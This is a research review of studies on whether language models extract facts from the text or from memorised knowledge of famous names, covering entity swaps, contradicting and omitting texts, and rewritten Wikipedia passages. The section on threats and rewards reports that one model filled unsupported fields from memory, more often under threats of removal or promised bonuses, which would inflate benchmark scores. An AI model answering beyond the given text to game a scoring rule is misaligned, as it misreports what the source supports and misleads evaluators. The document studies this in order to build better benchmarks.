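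*Pointing out the Shortcomings of Relation Extraction Models with Semantically Motivated Adversarials* (Nolano, Blum and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of replacing the names in a sentence. In "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa", a same-role swap might replace Leonardo with Michelangelo, who also appears as a creator elsewhere in the data. A same-type swap might use Barack Obama, a person who appears with other relations, and a different-type swap might use the company Stratolaunch. Masking replaces the name with a marker. When both names were changed, average F1 across the models fell from 68.0 on the standard test to 48.1 for same-role swaps, 39.2 for same-type swaps, 16.0 for different-type swaps and 14.5 for masking.

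Several studies tested LUKE, a language model that represents named things as well as words, so comparing them can show how much the result depends on the edit. The first row of the table comes from *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction* (Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues, 2025).

| Study | Change to the names | Original F1 | Altered F1 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
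| Mensah and colleagues | Other names of the same type, from Wikipedia | 71.1 | 63.8 | 10% |
| Nolano and colleagues | Same role | 72.0 | 64.9 | 10% |
| Nolano and colleagues | Same type, other relation | 72.0 | 57.3 | 20% |
| Wang, Hooi and colleagues | Same type, up to 200 draws | 72.7 | 45.0 | 38% |
| Nolano and colleagues | Different type | 72.0 | 31.7 | 56% |
| Nolano and colleagues | Both names masked | 72.0 | 27.7 | 62% |

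Wang, Hooi and colleagues report a fall of 44% for LUKE, but their two scores give 38%. The comparison is rough because Nolano and colleagues altered only the 6,277 test sentences in which they could link both items to Wikidata, but took their original score from the full test set. Still, the figures for one model range from 10% to 62%, so no single figure measures how much it depends on names.

Repeated drawing probably explains much of the difference between 10% and 38%. In *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023) tested another model, RoBERTa, on the benchmark produced by the 200-draw procedure. RoBERTa's F1 fell by only 12.4%, from 71.1 to 62.3, perhaps because the search had not targeted its mistakes.

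Masking names lowered scores more than any other change in Nolano and colleagues' tests but had a much smaller effect in Peng and colleagues', mainly because the models were trained differently. Peng and colleagues trained a separate version of BERT for each format, so the sentence-only version had seen thousands of sentences with placeholders during training. Nolano and colleagues tested models that had been fine-tuned on ordinary names and had never seen masks. LUKE scored 63.6 on TACRED when Mensah and colleagues trained it with placeholders, compared with 27.7 in Nolano and colleagues' masking test. Mensah and colleagues' placeholders also indicated entity types, which would have helped.

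One of the models that Nolano and colleagues tested scored zero on masked sentences. This may be because it had built-in rules about which types of thing each relation can connect, and the researchers had set the type of every masked item to "none". The models in general tended to fall back on "no relation", the most common label in training. The effect of masking shows that the models need some name in that position, but not that they need to know whose name it is. Nolano and colleagues go further and take it as proof that the models rely heavily on the wording of names.

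### Name patterns and knowledge of the person

A fine-tuned model can answer from a name because it learned a pattern from the benchmark's training examples, as BERT did with Washington, or because it learned something about the person in pretraining, such as that Bill Gates founded Microsoft. For a benchmark that tests general-purpose models on biographies, the concern is what they learned about people in pretraining, because those models haven't been fine-tuned on the benchmark and could have learned its name patterns only through contamination.

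Names-only tests of fine-tuned models don't separate what a model learned about the names in pretraining from the patterns it learned from the training data. In Peng and colleagues' results, most of the names-only score seems to come from training patterns. The convolutional network scored 0.434 from names alone, close to BERT's 0.466 and level with MTB's 0.433, even though it had no language-model pretraining to teach it about the people and companies. TACRED also makes such patterns easy to learn because it often reuses names. Wang, Hooi and colleagues counted only 420 different subject names in its 15,509 test sentences, and one company, ShopperTrak, was the subject of 270.

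Sentence-only tests remove both sources at once, along with everything else a name conveys. Replacing names with new ones from Wikipedia also disrupts both, so a fall in score doesn't show which one mattered. Same-role swaps are a little more informative, because they can make a sentence false. Remembering who painted what doesn't help a model label "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Scream", yet LUKE lost only 10% on swaps like this. Knowledge of particular facts therefore seems to have contributed little to its score, although a general association with painting would survive a swap between artists as similar as Michelangelo and Leonardo.

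A cleaner test would compare famous names with unknown ones, using only names absent from the benchmark's training examples. Any difference could then come from pretraining but not from fine-tuning. These TACRED studies did not make that comparison.

### Whole documents

Extraction benchmarks usually use documents rather than single sentences. Two 2024 studies replaced names throughout Wikipedia passages from Re-DocRED, a benchmark in which a model must find all the relations among the people, places and other things in a passage.

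Meng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Document-Level Relation Extraction Models to Entity Name Variations*, linked the entities in test passages to Wikidata and replaced them with others of the same detailed type, such as one boy band with another. If a passage used two names for a record label, so did the new version. This changed about 93% of the entities. The best fine-tuned model's F1 fell from 79.3 to 57.0. Models mostly missed relations rather than inventing them. For one model, the share of true relations it found fell from 65.5% to 37.2%, while the share of its answers that were correct fell only from 85.0% to 81.5%. The relative loss was about twice as large for relations between entities that never appear in the same sentence.

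Meng and colleagues also measured both possible causes. They estimated fame roughly, by counting how often each item appears in Wikidata's relations. With the new names, the median count fell from 81 to 13, and the share of mentions that also appeared in the training passages fell from 27.3% to 6.9%. Because both measures fell together, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two causes.

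Modarressi, Köksal and Schütze (2024), in *Consistent Document-Level Relation Extraction via Counterfactuals*, looked only at relations that a model had extracted correctly from the original text. When the names in the text were replaced, the model still found 68.6% of these relations. They attribute the loss of the other 30% or so to the model's reliance on names and outside knowledge, but faulty edits probably account for some of it, since the new text supported only 45 of 50 altered relations checked by hand. One edit replaced the title of an Eminem song with "The Ultimate Collection", which sounds more like an album than a single, and the model failed to identify it as part of a record.

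Retraining provides better evidence. When Modarressi and colleagues trained the model on both original and altered passages, it kept 88.3% of its correct extractions, and its F1 on the original passages fell only from 78.0 to 76.3. So the altered passages must have contained enough information for most of the answers that the first model missed.

Some of Re-DocRED's gold labels are not evident from the passage. Suppose a passage mentions Paris and France without saying that Paris is in France. A model that knows some geography can still give the expected label. If Paris is changed to Lima and France to Norway, the label is carried over to the new names, but neither the text nor geography supports it. The score then falls both because the model's outside knowledge no longer helps and because the gold label was already faulty before the renaming.

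### Large language models

Large language models can do relation extraction from instructions and a few examples, without fine-tuning on the benchmark. This removes one of the two causes, unless the benchmark has leaked into their training data.

Wang, Mo and colleagues give an example in which GPT-3.5 was told that "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99" and asked to choose between "founder" and "visitor". It chose "founder". Their main experiment used sentences that state a different relation from the one originally recorded for the two names. They replaced the names with placeholders and defined each one with a short list of similar names, so that Bill Gates became someone who "can be any of" Gates, Jeff Bezos and Steve Jobs. With these definitions, GPT-3.5 scored an F1 of 71.8. Without them, the memorisation ratio fell to zero, but F1 also fell to 37.9. The original relation was the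 wrong answer for these sentences, so the lower score must come from information loss or difficulty with bare placeholders, rather than the loss of helpful memories.

Meng and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo on their renamed passages. With three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's F1 fell from 32.4 to 23.1, a relative fall of 29%, similar to that of the fine-tuned models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 16.0 to 13.0. Knowledge of the subjects, memory of the Wikipedia pages and inconsistencies in the renamed passages could all explain these falls, but fine-tuning on the benchmark can't. Both models also clearly had trouble with the task itself, since their scores were low even on the original passages.

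The researchers then added a renamed copy of each worked example and told the models to rely on the text instead of the names. GPT-4 Turbo improved on both versions, to 34.3 and 25.1, but the gap was almost unchanged at 9.2 points. With one worked example, the gap narrowed from 6.8 points to 5.3.

GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and few studies have repeated this kind of test with newer ones. Mensah and colleagues (2025) tested fine-tuned models, and they note that their method for reducing reliance on names does not easily extend to large language models. In their experiments, the effect of replacing names depended on the source of the text. LUKE's F1 fell by 7.3 points on TACRED and 5.1 on biomedical text, but by only 1.6 on financial text.

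Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on relation extraction from news, Wikipedia, other web text and literature. On the general benchmarks, the two models averaged 0.69 and 0.66 without worked examples. A fine-tuned model with half a billion parameters averaged 0.83, which Christou and Tsoumakas attribute to its training on the task. Some of that advantage could come from name patterns in the training examples, and some of the larger models' scores could come from knowledge of the people named in the texts. The prompts kept the original names, so the scores can't show how much either contributed.

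Two other 2026 studies come close to what a benchmark builder needs. Tighidet and colleagues replaced names throughout Wikipedia passages, but had models answer questions instead of filling in a form. Wang and Song did use a form and control names with current models, but they wrote very short descriptions instead of taking documents from the web.

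## Texts that contradict or omit a known fact about a famous person

Some tests keep a famous person's name but change or remove facts about them, so that a remembered answer can't have come from the text. The relation-extraction studies instead changed names and mostly kept the facts. Researchers have studied contradiction far more than omission, and results for one poorly predict results for the other.

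### Swapped answers

Longpre and colleagues ran the best-known early test of contradiction in 2021. They took questions answered by a person, place, organisation, date or number, and replaced that answer throughout the accompanying passage with another of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917, and the model was asked whom the US fought in the First World War. Across the questions, they counted how often the model gave the original answer (here, Germany), the substitute (Taiwan) or something else.

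The main model was T5, an early language model, fine-tuned on Natural Questions. It rarely gave the new answer more than half the time, and it gave the old one in up to 20% of cases. A version fine-tuned on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, gave the old answer in up to 75%.

Most of this memory came from the fine-tuning examples. The table gives the memorisation ratio, which is the share of old answers among old and new ones combined. The last column is for a model that also trained on passages with swapped answers.

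| Test questions | Ratio | Ratio after training on swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Used in fine-tuning | 29.5% | 2.6% |
| New, but the answer appears in the fine-tuning set | 27.1% | 1.9% |
| New, and the answer does not appear there | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| From NewsQA | 9.3% | 0.6% |

T5's pretraining data probably contained many of the facts in the third row, but the model almost never retained them. The experiment is therefore much weaker evidence about general knowledge of famous people than about memorisation of a benchmark's own questions and answers.

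Larger versions of T5 relied more on memory. On questions with familiar answers, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. It also rose for unfamiliar answers in the largest models.

The passages used in fine-tuning also mattered. Longpre and colleagues found them with search software, which often returned a passage that lacked the answer. Such examples teach a model to answer from memory. The ratio rose when the researchers used worse search results and fell when they used passages known to contain the answer. Adding swapped passages to the fine-tuning data also lowered the ratio, and it raised accuracy on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers from 32.9% to 40.0%.

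Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, repeated the test with a version of T5 that can combine up to 100 passages. They swapped the answer in every passage that mentioned it. These are their results for Natural Questions:

| Passages per question in training | Training passages include the answer | Passages in the test | Old answer | New answer | Ratio |
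|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5% | 1 | 10.1% | 61.1% | 14.1% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 5 | 2.7% | 53.1% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 88.7% | 100 | 2.4% | 64.5% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 88.7% | 1 | 1.1% | 71.3% | 1.5% |

The last row suggests that the reliability of the training passages mattered more than the number of test passages. The number still made some difference on TriviaQA, where a model trained with 100 passages had a ratio of 13.3% when tested with one passage and 8.5% when tested with 100. When only some of the passages contained the new answer, models favoured the answer they had memorised.

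The ratio leaves out answers that match neither value, and in the third row those made up a third of the total.

### Contradiction in newer models

Current commercial models usually answer from the text they are given, even when it contradicts a known fact. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on 450 questions from PopQA, each preceded by one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the false answer 98–99% of the time, almost as often for the best-known subjects as for obscure ones. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, gave it for 95% of the obscure subjects but 72% of the best-known.

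The models could answer only 40–62% of these questions correctly without a text, so many of the questions involved no real conflict. But in a variant where the prompt also repeated the model's earlier answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer 98% of the time, whether or not its earlier answer had been right.

Fame did matter when the models answered the question one turn before seeing the false sentence. Claude and GPT-5.5 then switched to the false answer for about 95% of obscure subjects and 71–72% of the best-known. The wording of the instructions had an even larger effect. All five models gave the false answer essentially every time when told to use only the document, but between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge.

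Jeripity Venkata contrasts these results with those of Longpre and colleagues, whose models supposedly ignored the passage about 47% of the time. This appears to be a misreading, because Chen and colleagues, summarising the same experiment, give 47% as the share of new answers and 17% as the share of old ones.

Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, used a task closer to structured extraction. They gave seven open models texts with a false occupation, birth year or nationality for a celebrity, and included only facts that each model already knew. The models gave the remembered occupation in 10–60% of cases, nationality in 2–70% and birth year in 0–7%.

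These rates are not directly comparable with the commercial models' better ones, because the tasks differ. The prompt instructed the models to use the text "and your knowledge", and the occupation question asked what the person was most famous for, which could reasonably be read as a question about the real celebrity. The results therefore show which source a model relies on more when it may use both, whereas an extraction task allows only the text.

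Such preferences can also depend heavily on wording. *Memory vs. Context?* found that larger open models more often gave the remembered answer when a statement contradicted it. But rephrasing the question alone changed the share of remembered answers by up to 95 percentage points in a single model. A model can also seem to be reading carefully when it just doesn't know the fact. In the same paper, some small models almost never gave a book's real author, because they didn't know who had written it.

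The measured effect of false data can also depend on the scorer. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), models turned structured data into sentences, and another language model rated how faithful the sentences were. Sentences based on false data scored 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale than those based on true data. With a different rater, the gap was three to four times as large.

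### The 995 public figures

Wang and Song tested contradiction and omission in October 2026, using the same people, models and instructions for both. They started with the previous year's 1,000 most-viewed English Wikipedia articles about people and removed five that weren't about individuals, such as a duo and a dynasty. Of the remaining 995 people, 382 worked in film and television, 229 in sport, 147 in music and 123 in politics.

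The researchers took each person's remembered labels from Wikidata. The form had 16 options for occupation, six for country, five for age bracket and four for gender. The researchers paired each famous person with up to four control names, 3,906 in total.

There were four kinds of text:

| Kind of text | Example content | Correct occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit contradiction | A 58-year-old plumber who lives in Winnipeg | Plumber |
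| Implied contradiction | Someone born in 1968 who fixes leaking pipes and lives in Winnipeg | Plumber |
| Omission | Someone who has joined a choir and practises every evening | Cannot determine |
| Agreement | The famous person's real details | The real occupation |

The prompt's instructions were to use only information stated or clearly implied in the text, and to choose "cannot determine" if that wasn't enough. They didn't mention famous people or the purpose of the study. Over the whole project, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna each answered 121,594 different prompts, once per prompt.

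Before collecting any data, Wang and Song divided the people into an exploration group of 300 and a confirmation group of 695. They looked for patterns in the exploration group, then fixed the method of analysis and ten comparisons for each model. They ran that plan once on the confirmation group. This guards against the common mistake of trying many comparisons and reporting the ones that happen to look striking.

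### Contradiction and omission compared

The table gives the famous-name effect in percentage points, with unrelated invented names as the controls.

| Text and field | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, explicit or implied, any field | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Omission, occupation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 |
| Omission, age bracket | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.9 |
| Omission, country | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.8 |

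When the text contradicted the remembered facts, no model gave a remembered label. All three chose the text's occupation at least 99.9% of the time when the text stated it outright. When the text only implied it, Claude was right 93.9% of the time, but its mistakes didn't lean towards the remembered labels. Wang and Song attribute the mistakes to difficulty with the clues.

When the text omitted the facts, Claude and Gemini always chose "cannot determine" for occupation, age and country. Luna sometimes filled them in for famous names and, rarely, for near-miss spellings of those names, but never for invented names or names that shared only a first name or surname with the famous person. The 95% intervals for Luna's three effects were 14.5 to 19.3, 12.6 to 17.4 and 5.3 to 8.4 points. In the confirmation group alone, the effects were 16.3, 13.8 and 6.2 points.

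Luna gave 359 unsupported labels in these three fields, and 354 were true of the real person: 163 of 167 occupations, 124 of 125 age brackets and all 67 countries.

Wang and Song add that the effect on occupation was 17.2 points for the 947 people whom Luna recognised and zero for the 14 it didn't. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because if recognition made no difference and Luna filled in 17% of occupations at random, there would be a 7% chance of finding none among 14 people. The control names are much better evidence that Luna was using knowledge of the individual.

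The pattern was different for gender, which all three models sometimes inferred from the name, famous or invented, when the text gave no clue. With invented names, Claude chose "cannot determine" 83.1% of the time and Gemini 90.5%. Guessing gender from a name requires no knowledge of the individual, so Wang and Song left gender out of their main measure.

Famous names did affect Gemini in another experiment, despite its zeros here. The models read brief notes about job applicants' hobbies and rated their suitability for a senior leadership role from 1 to 10. Gemini gave applicants with invented names an average of 1.08, and famous names raised this by 0.28 points, a result that held up in the confirmation group. Luna's ratings rose by 0.22 points, but this was no longer statistically reliable in the confirmation group after correction for multiple comparisons. Claude's average didn't change.

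Other work also suggests that models differ in how they handle missing information. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Joren and colleagues in which strong models often invented an answer when the text was insufficient. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, found the opposite with a small version of Llama 3.1 instructed to answer only from the text. The model answered 83.7% of questions correctly when asked to answer from memory, but gave no answer in any of the 147 trials with passages on unrelated subjects.

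### Why omission might be different

Paraselli and colleagues' research on the inner workings of open models offers one explanation. In three of their models, they found that processing a name normally brings up stored facts about the person, and that a conflicting statement in the text suppresses this. When they stopped the model from connecting the name with that statement, it gave many more remembered answers. If Luna works in a similar way, a text about a plumber would suppress its memory of a singer, while a text about a vegetable garden would not, because it contains no conflicting statement.

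Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, found a related imbalance in three very small models. They changed the models' internal activity to push them towards copying from the text or towards recall. A small push was enough to make a model copy, but restoring recall took a push about ten times as strong and often damaged the writing. When the text was vague, the unaltered models tended to recall facts. However, the researchers had instructed them to do so when the text was unclear, whereas Wang and Song's instructions prohibited it. Nobody has tested either explanation in Luna.

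Another possibility is that the models took the contradicting texts to be about someone else, since those texts changed the person's job, age and country all at once. A sensible reader would assume that a 58-year-old plumber from Winnipeg named Sheryl Crow isn't the singer and would set aside what they knew about the singer, but a Sheryl Crow who likes long walks could easily be the famous one. The models may therefore have been judging who the text was about as well as weighing its facts against their memory.

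The experiment can't separate these explanations. A text that kept most of the singer's real biography and changed only her birth year would be a better test, because it would clearly be about her and not a namesake. Studies that replace only some of the facts in Wikipedia passages come closer to this.

### Lasting fame

Luna was much more likely to fill in an occupation for people whose Wikipedia articles had drawn steady attention over the year. The effect was 30.7 points for this group, 18.0 for people with intermittent attention and 7.3 for those with a single month's spike. Total views mattered much less. The most- and least-viewed thirds of the sample differed by only 6.0 points, which could be chance.

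The most likely reason is that long-standing public figures appear in much more of the training data, although Wang and Song didn't measure that directly. Recognition alone can't explain the pattern, because Luna recognised 99.1% of even the least-viewed third. The effect also varied by profession, from 26.5 points for musicians and 23.6 for politicians to 13.9 for people in film and television. Musicians may have had steadier attention than actors, and the published breakdowns don't separate the effect of steady attention from that of profession.

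Page views alone are an unreliable way to choose people for a benchmark. Someone who made the news for one month can have as many page views as an established singer but be a much weaker test of whether a model adds facts from memory.

### Threats and rewards in the instructions

Wang and Song reran the texts that contradicted or omitted the facts, adding one sentence to the prompt. In one version, they asked the model to work as fast as possible. In another, they warned that experts would check the labels and that "annotators with low accuracy are removed from the project". In a third, they promised a bonus for every specific label, but nothing for "cannot determine". The table gives Luna's famous-name effect, in points, for the texts that omitted the facts.

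| Field | Standard | Speed | Threat | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 17.0 | 20.0 | 25.7 | 29.3 |
| Age bracket | 14.9 | 16.8 | 23.1 | 27.4 |
| Country | 6.8 | 11.0 | 16.6 | 14.6 |

Occupation labels also increased under both the threat and the reward in the confirmation group. The reward's effect is unsurprising because the reward was for specific labels. The threat's effect is more interesting because most people would expect a demand for accuracy to make a model more careful. But Luna's remembered labels were nearly always true of the real person. Under the threat, 603 of its 617 unsupported labels were true. Filling in the form from memory was therefore a good strategy if Luna took "accuracy" to mean agreement with the facts.

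Claude and Gemini stayed at or below 0.1 points with every version of the prompt. Contradicting texts also remained effective, and no model gave the remembered label in more than 0.1% of cases.

Benchmarks can create the same incentives without mentioning a bonus. A prompt might tell the model to complete every field, or the scoring rules might give no credit for leaving one blank. Wang and Song didn't test either of these, but a builder who uses them should expect more remembered labels from a model like Luna.

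### A reminder and a mask

Two safeguards reduced Luna's effect to zero in all three fields. The first was a reminder that the person might share a name with a public figure but was not that figure, followed by an instruction to label only what the text says about the person. The second was name masking. Both kept accuracy at 99% or higher for occupation, age and country when the text stated them.

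However, the reminder made Luna worse at labelling gender, even when the text stated it. Its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 77.7%, while masking raised it to 100%. Claude's accuracy barely changed with the reminder, and Gemini's stayed at 100%.

Wang and Song think the reminder made Luna too sceptical of clues in the text, such as pronouns. Excess caution can explain only about 3 of the 8 points lost, because "cannot determine" answers rose from 8.0% to 11.2%. The rest must be wrong labels, which rose from about 6% to 11%. Masking avoids this problem because it leaves the pronoun as the only clue to gender.

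The reminder has a bigger drawback for benchmarks that use real biographies, because there it would be false. Telling the model that a text about the singer Sheryl Crow is not about her might still discourage recall, but it could also make the model treat accurate details as unreliable. The reminder's success also fits the idea that Luna uses memory when it matches the text to a known person. It isn't proof, because the reminder also repeated the instruction to rely on the text.

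Masking doesn't have this drawback. Wang and Song also suggest running each text with and without the name and checking any answers that differ. This flagged 12.5% of Luna's answers, 6.3% of Claude's and 1.6% of Gemini's. When the text supported the answer, the check raised a false alarm in at most 1.0% of cases. But if a masked biography still reveals its subject, the model might give the same remembered answer to both versions, and the check would miss it.

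### How far the result extends

The texts were one or two sentences long and followed templates, which makes the cause of the effect unusually clear but leaves open how large it would be in longer documents. A real biography that omits someone's occupation usually contains other details about their life. Those details could make the person easier to recognise and so encourage recall. They could also support a legitimate inference, such as when a text mentions an album and a tour. The effect shrank when the task changed slightly. In the notes about job applicants, which also mentioned only hobbies, famous names shifted Luna's occupation labels by 4.4 points, compared with 17.0 in the main test.

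The sample covers only very well-known people, and the results for short-lived fame suggest that the effect would be smaller for people with less coverage. This is a limited problem for benchmarks built from Wikipedia, which tend to favour well-documented people. The sample has a larger gap in scientists, business leaders and people known mainly outside the English-speaking world.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Luna as the company's fastest and most cost-efficient model, and Sol as the flagship. Sol might do better than Luna because it follows instructions more closely, or worse because it has memorised more, and the existing results don't show which.

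Each model answered each prompt once. With 995 people, that gives a fairly precise average, but it does not show how consistent the model is about any one person. A rate of 17% could mean that Luna always fills in the occupation for 17% of people, or that it does so 17% of the time for everyone. The differences by type of fame rule out the second possibility, but only repeated answers would show how close Luna is to the first. Anyone who tests a single famous person once could easily miss the shortcut.

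Wang and Song counted a label as remembered only if it exactly matched the one from Wikidata, so they describe their estimates as lower bounds. The exact-match rule hardly affects the omission results, since only five of Luna's 359 labels failed to match. It could affect the results for implied contradictions more, because a wrong answer there might be close to the remembered label without matching it. With explicit contradictions, the models gave so few wrong answers that the rule could have missed almost no remembered labels.

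The confirmation group doesn't address most of these limits, because it used the same texts, prompts and models with different people. It is strong evidence that the results aren't a chance feature of the people in the exploration group, but it provides no evidence about other kinds of document. Similarly, if a model gives no remembered labels for about 1,000 people, its true rate on such texts is probably below 0.3%, but its rate on full biographies could be higher.

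### What a test of contradictions would miss

A benchmark builder who had used only the contradicting texts would have found no problem with any of the three models. All three had copying rates of zero, and ignorance couldn't explain this because the models recognised nearly all of the famous people.

A contradicting text always supplies an answer to copy, so it doesn't test whether a model will leave a field blank when the text has no answer. Luna followed contradicting texts even when the prompt included threats and rewards, but the same prompts made it fill in fields more often when the text gave no answer.

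Suppose Wikidata supplies a benchmark's gold labels, and one field in ten asks for an occupation the passage never mentions. At its standard rate of 17%, Luna would score about 1.7 points higher on the whole benchmark than a model that correctly answers "cannot determine". With the reward in the prompt, it would score about 2.9 points higher. These gains would be small, but they could put Luna ahead of a model that reads slightly better.

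The remedy is to check every gold label against the passage and leave the field empty if the passage doesn't support the label. When a gold label is explicitly empty, *ExtractBench* counts any value the model supplies as a hallucination, even if the value is true. It has a separate category, omission, for values that are in the document but that the model fails to return.

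## Wikipedia passages rewritten with invented names, dates and figures

Wang and Song's texts were a sentence or two long, but most extraction benchmarks use whole documents. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet and colleagues took 100 real passages about well-known subjects and made ten copies of each with invented names, dates and figures. They then asked nine models the same 12 questions about every version. Most passages are introductions to Wikipedia articles on subjects such as prize winners, companies, countries and space missions, but those about public attacks come from news reports. Some questions ask for a fact that the passage states outright, which is much the same task as filling in a form.

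### Templates and matched questions

The idea comes from tests of mathematics. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics, and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. Conditions on the numbers keep the answers sensible, for example by ensuring that sweets divide evenly among children. A program filled in each template 50 times. All 25 models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, although some of the drops were negligible. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

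A template ensures that the original and altered versions ask the same question. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) had no such safeguard in *CofCA*. They replaced names and other key terms in 300 Wikipedia passages, paraphrased the edited text by translating it into Chinese and back, and had a language model write 900 new questions about it. They compared these with 900 questions from three existing benchmarks based on Wikipedia. GPT-4's answers exactly matched the reference answer for 57–70% of the existing questions, depending on the benchmark, but only 42–53% of the new ones, depending on how many steps they required. Wu and colleagues took the gap as a sign of contamination.

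The scores support Tighidet and colleagues' objection that one set of questions may have been harder. GPT-4's scores on the three existing benchmarks differed by up to 12.6 points even without rewriting. Wu and colleagues also ran a closer comparison, using passages from one of those benchmarks, HotpotQA, and only questions that needed two steps. GPT-4's score fell from 71.4% to 65.6% after the replacements and to 63.5% after the paraphrasing. The total drop of 7.9 points is less than half the 16.8-point gap between HotpotQA and the two-step questions in the main comparison. About two of the 7.9 points came from the paraphrasing, which shouldn't have changed any facts.

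*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) used matched questions before *MemoReason* did. It used software to generate more than 6,000 linked documents from Wikidata facts, in one version with real names and another with invented ones. Models did better with the real names, and giving them access to the documents narrowed the gap but did not close it. *MemoReason* makes the same kind of comparison with documents that people wrote and questions that people checked.

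### Keeping a rewritten passage coherent

A Wikipedia introduction contains many more connected facts than a school mathematics problem. Suppose a passage reports 14 casualties, of whom 9 were injured and 5 died. A program that changed each figure separately might produce 12 casualties, 11 injured and 7 dead. The template therefore includes the rule

casualties = injured + dead

and a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, might choose 17, 11 and 6. Other rules keep events in their original order, preserve stated gaps between years, and make sure that a year falls in the century the text gives for it. The solver picks each new value from a range around the old one, so that nobody lives to 800.

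Invented names also have to fit related words and the rest of the passage. An invented country needs a matching word for its people, and a party that the text calls left-wing can't have a name that sounds conservative. Gu and colleagues similarly changed names that come from other names together, so renaming the city of Vancouver also meant renaming George Vancouver. Some descriptions identify a subject even without the name. Tighidet and colleagues made these vaguer, giving "the greatest sprinter" as an example, or left them alone if the passage depended on them.

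At least two people independently reviewed each of Claude's draft templates, and the team settled any disagreements. One audit found 15 subtly faulty questions, about 1.4% of the set at the time, and the team corrected them. That error rate is low for this kind of work, but the smallest overall gap between the original and rewritten passages was 1.3 points, so a few undetected faults could affect the results.

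### Answers that change, stay the same or can't be found

For 400 of the 1,200 questions, the answer changes with the text. If the question asks who founded a company, for example, the correct answer becomes the invented founder. For another 400, the answer is the same in every version, although the names and figures around it are new. The remaining 400 ask for something the passage doesn't contain, so the correct response is "Cannot be determined". A quarter of each group are extraction questions. The rest, which Tighidet and colleagues call reasoning questions, involve arithmetic, dates or some other inference.

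The table gives each model's accuracy on the original passages and the change, in percentage points, on the rewritten ones. In the last three columns, an asterisk marks a change whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Change, all questions | Reasoning, new answer | Extraction, new answer | Reasoning, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | −3.4 | −7.8* | −3.1 | −1.7 |
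| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7% | −3.4 | −8.0* | −7.8* | +0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8% | −3.0 | −6.6* | −5.0* | −1.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.8% | −3.1 | −7.0* | −7.0* | −3.3* |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 89.1% | −2.7 | −6.5* | −5.4* | −4.2* |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.3% | −1.3 | −6.5* | −4.2* | −0.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9% | −5.3 | −8.1* | −9.3* | −3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | −1.4 | −6.6* | −1.9 | +1.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.3% | −2.8 | −7.8* | −6.0 | −6.0* |

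Overall accuracy fell by 1.3 to 5.3 points. Llama lost only 1.4 points but got more than a fifth of the questions about the originals wrong, so a small drop isn't necessarily a sign of careful reading. A small drop can also mean a large relative increase in errors. Claude's error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%, nearly 1.8 times as high.

Scores fell mostly on questions whose answers changed in the rewriting. On reasoning questions with changed answers, all nine models did significantly worse, by 6.5 to 8.1 points. These questions make up a quarter of the benchmark but account for more than half of Claude's overall drop. On reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same, only three models did significantly worse, and two did slightly better.

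Extraction questions with new answers are the closest to structured extraction. Accuracy on them fell for all nine models, and significantly for six. Models failed more often to return a fact stated in the passage, so the effect isn't limited to difficult inferences.

The paper's abstract reports drops of "up to 15.7%". That figure is for OLMo 3 7B Instruct on non-numerical inferences with new answers. It is the largest of 108 results (nine models, four types of question and three types of answer), each based on 100 questions, and its 95% interval is 6.5 to 24.8 points. Across all its questions, the same model's score fell by 2.8 points.

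Tighidet and colleagues see a hint that, when the passage can't answer a question, models are more willing to answer from memory if the subject is familiar. GPT-5.6 Luna behaved this way in Wang and Song's tests. The evidence from Tighidet and colleagues is very weak. On reasoning questions that the passage can't answer, four models did better with the rewritten passages and five did worse. Only three of these changes were significant, and two of those were improvements. The questions are also a weaker test than Wang and Song's, because a model can fill in a missing fact from memory only if it knows the fact, and the results don't separate the questions where it did.

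### Copied answers

Tighidet and colleagues found that models' mistakes on the rewritten passages rarely matched the original answers. The rate of such matches was 1.0% to 3.2% on reasoning questions and at most 1.0% on extraction questions. Matches should have been common if the models usually answered from memory instead of reading.

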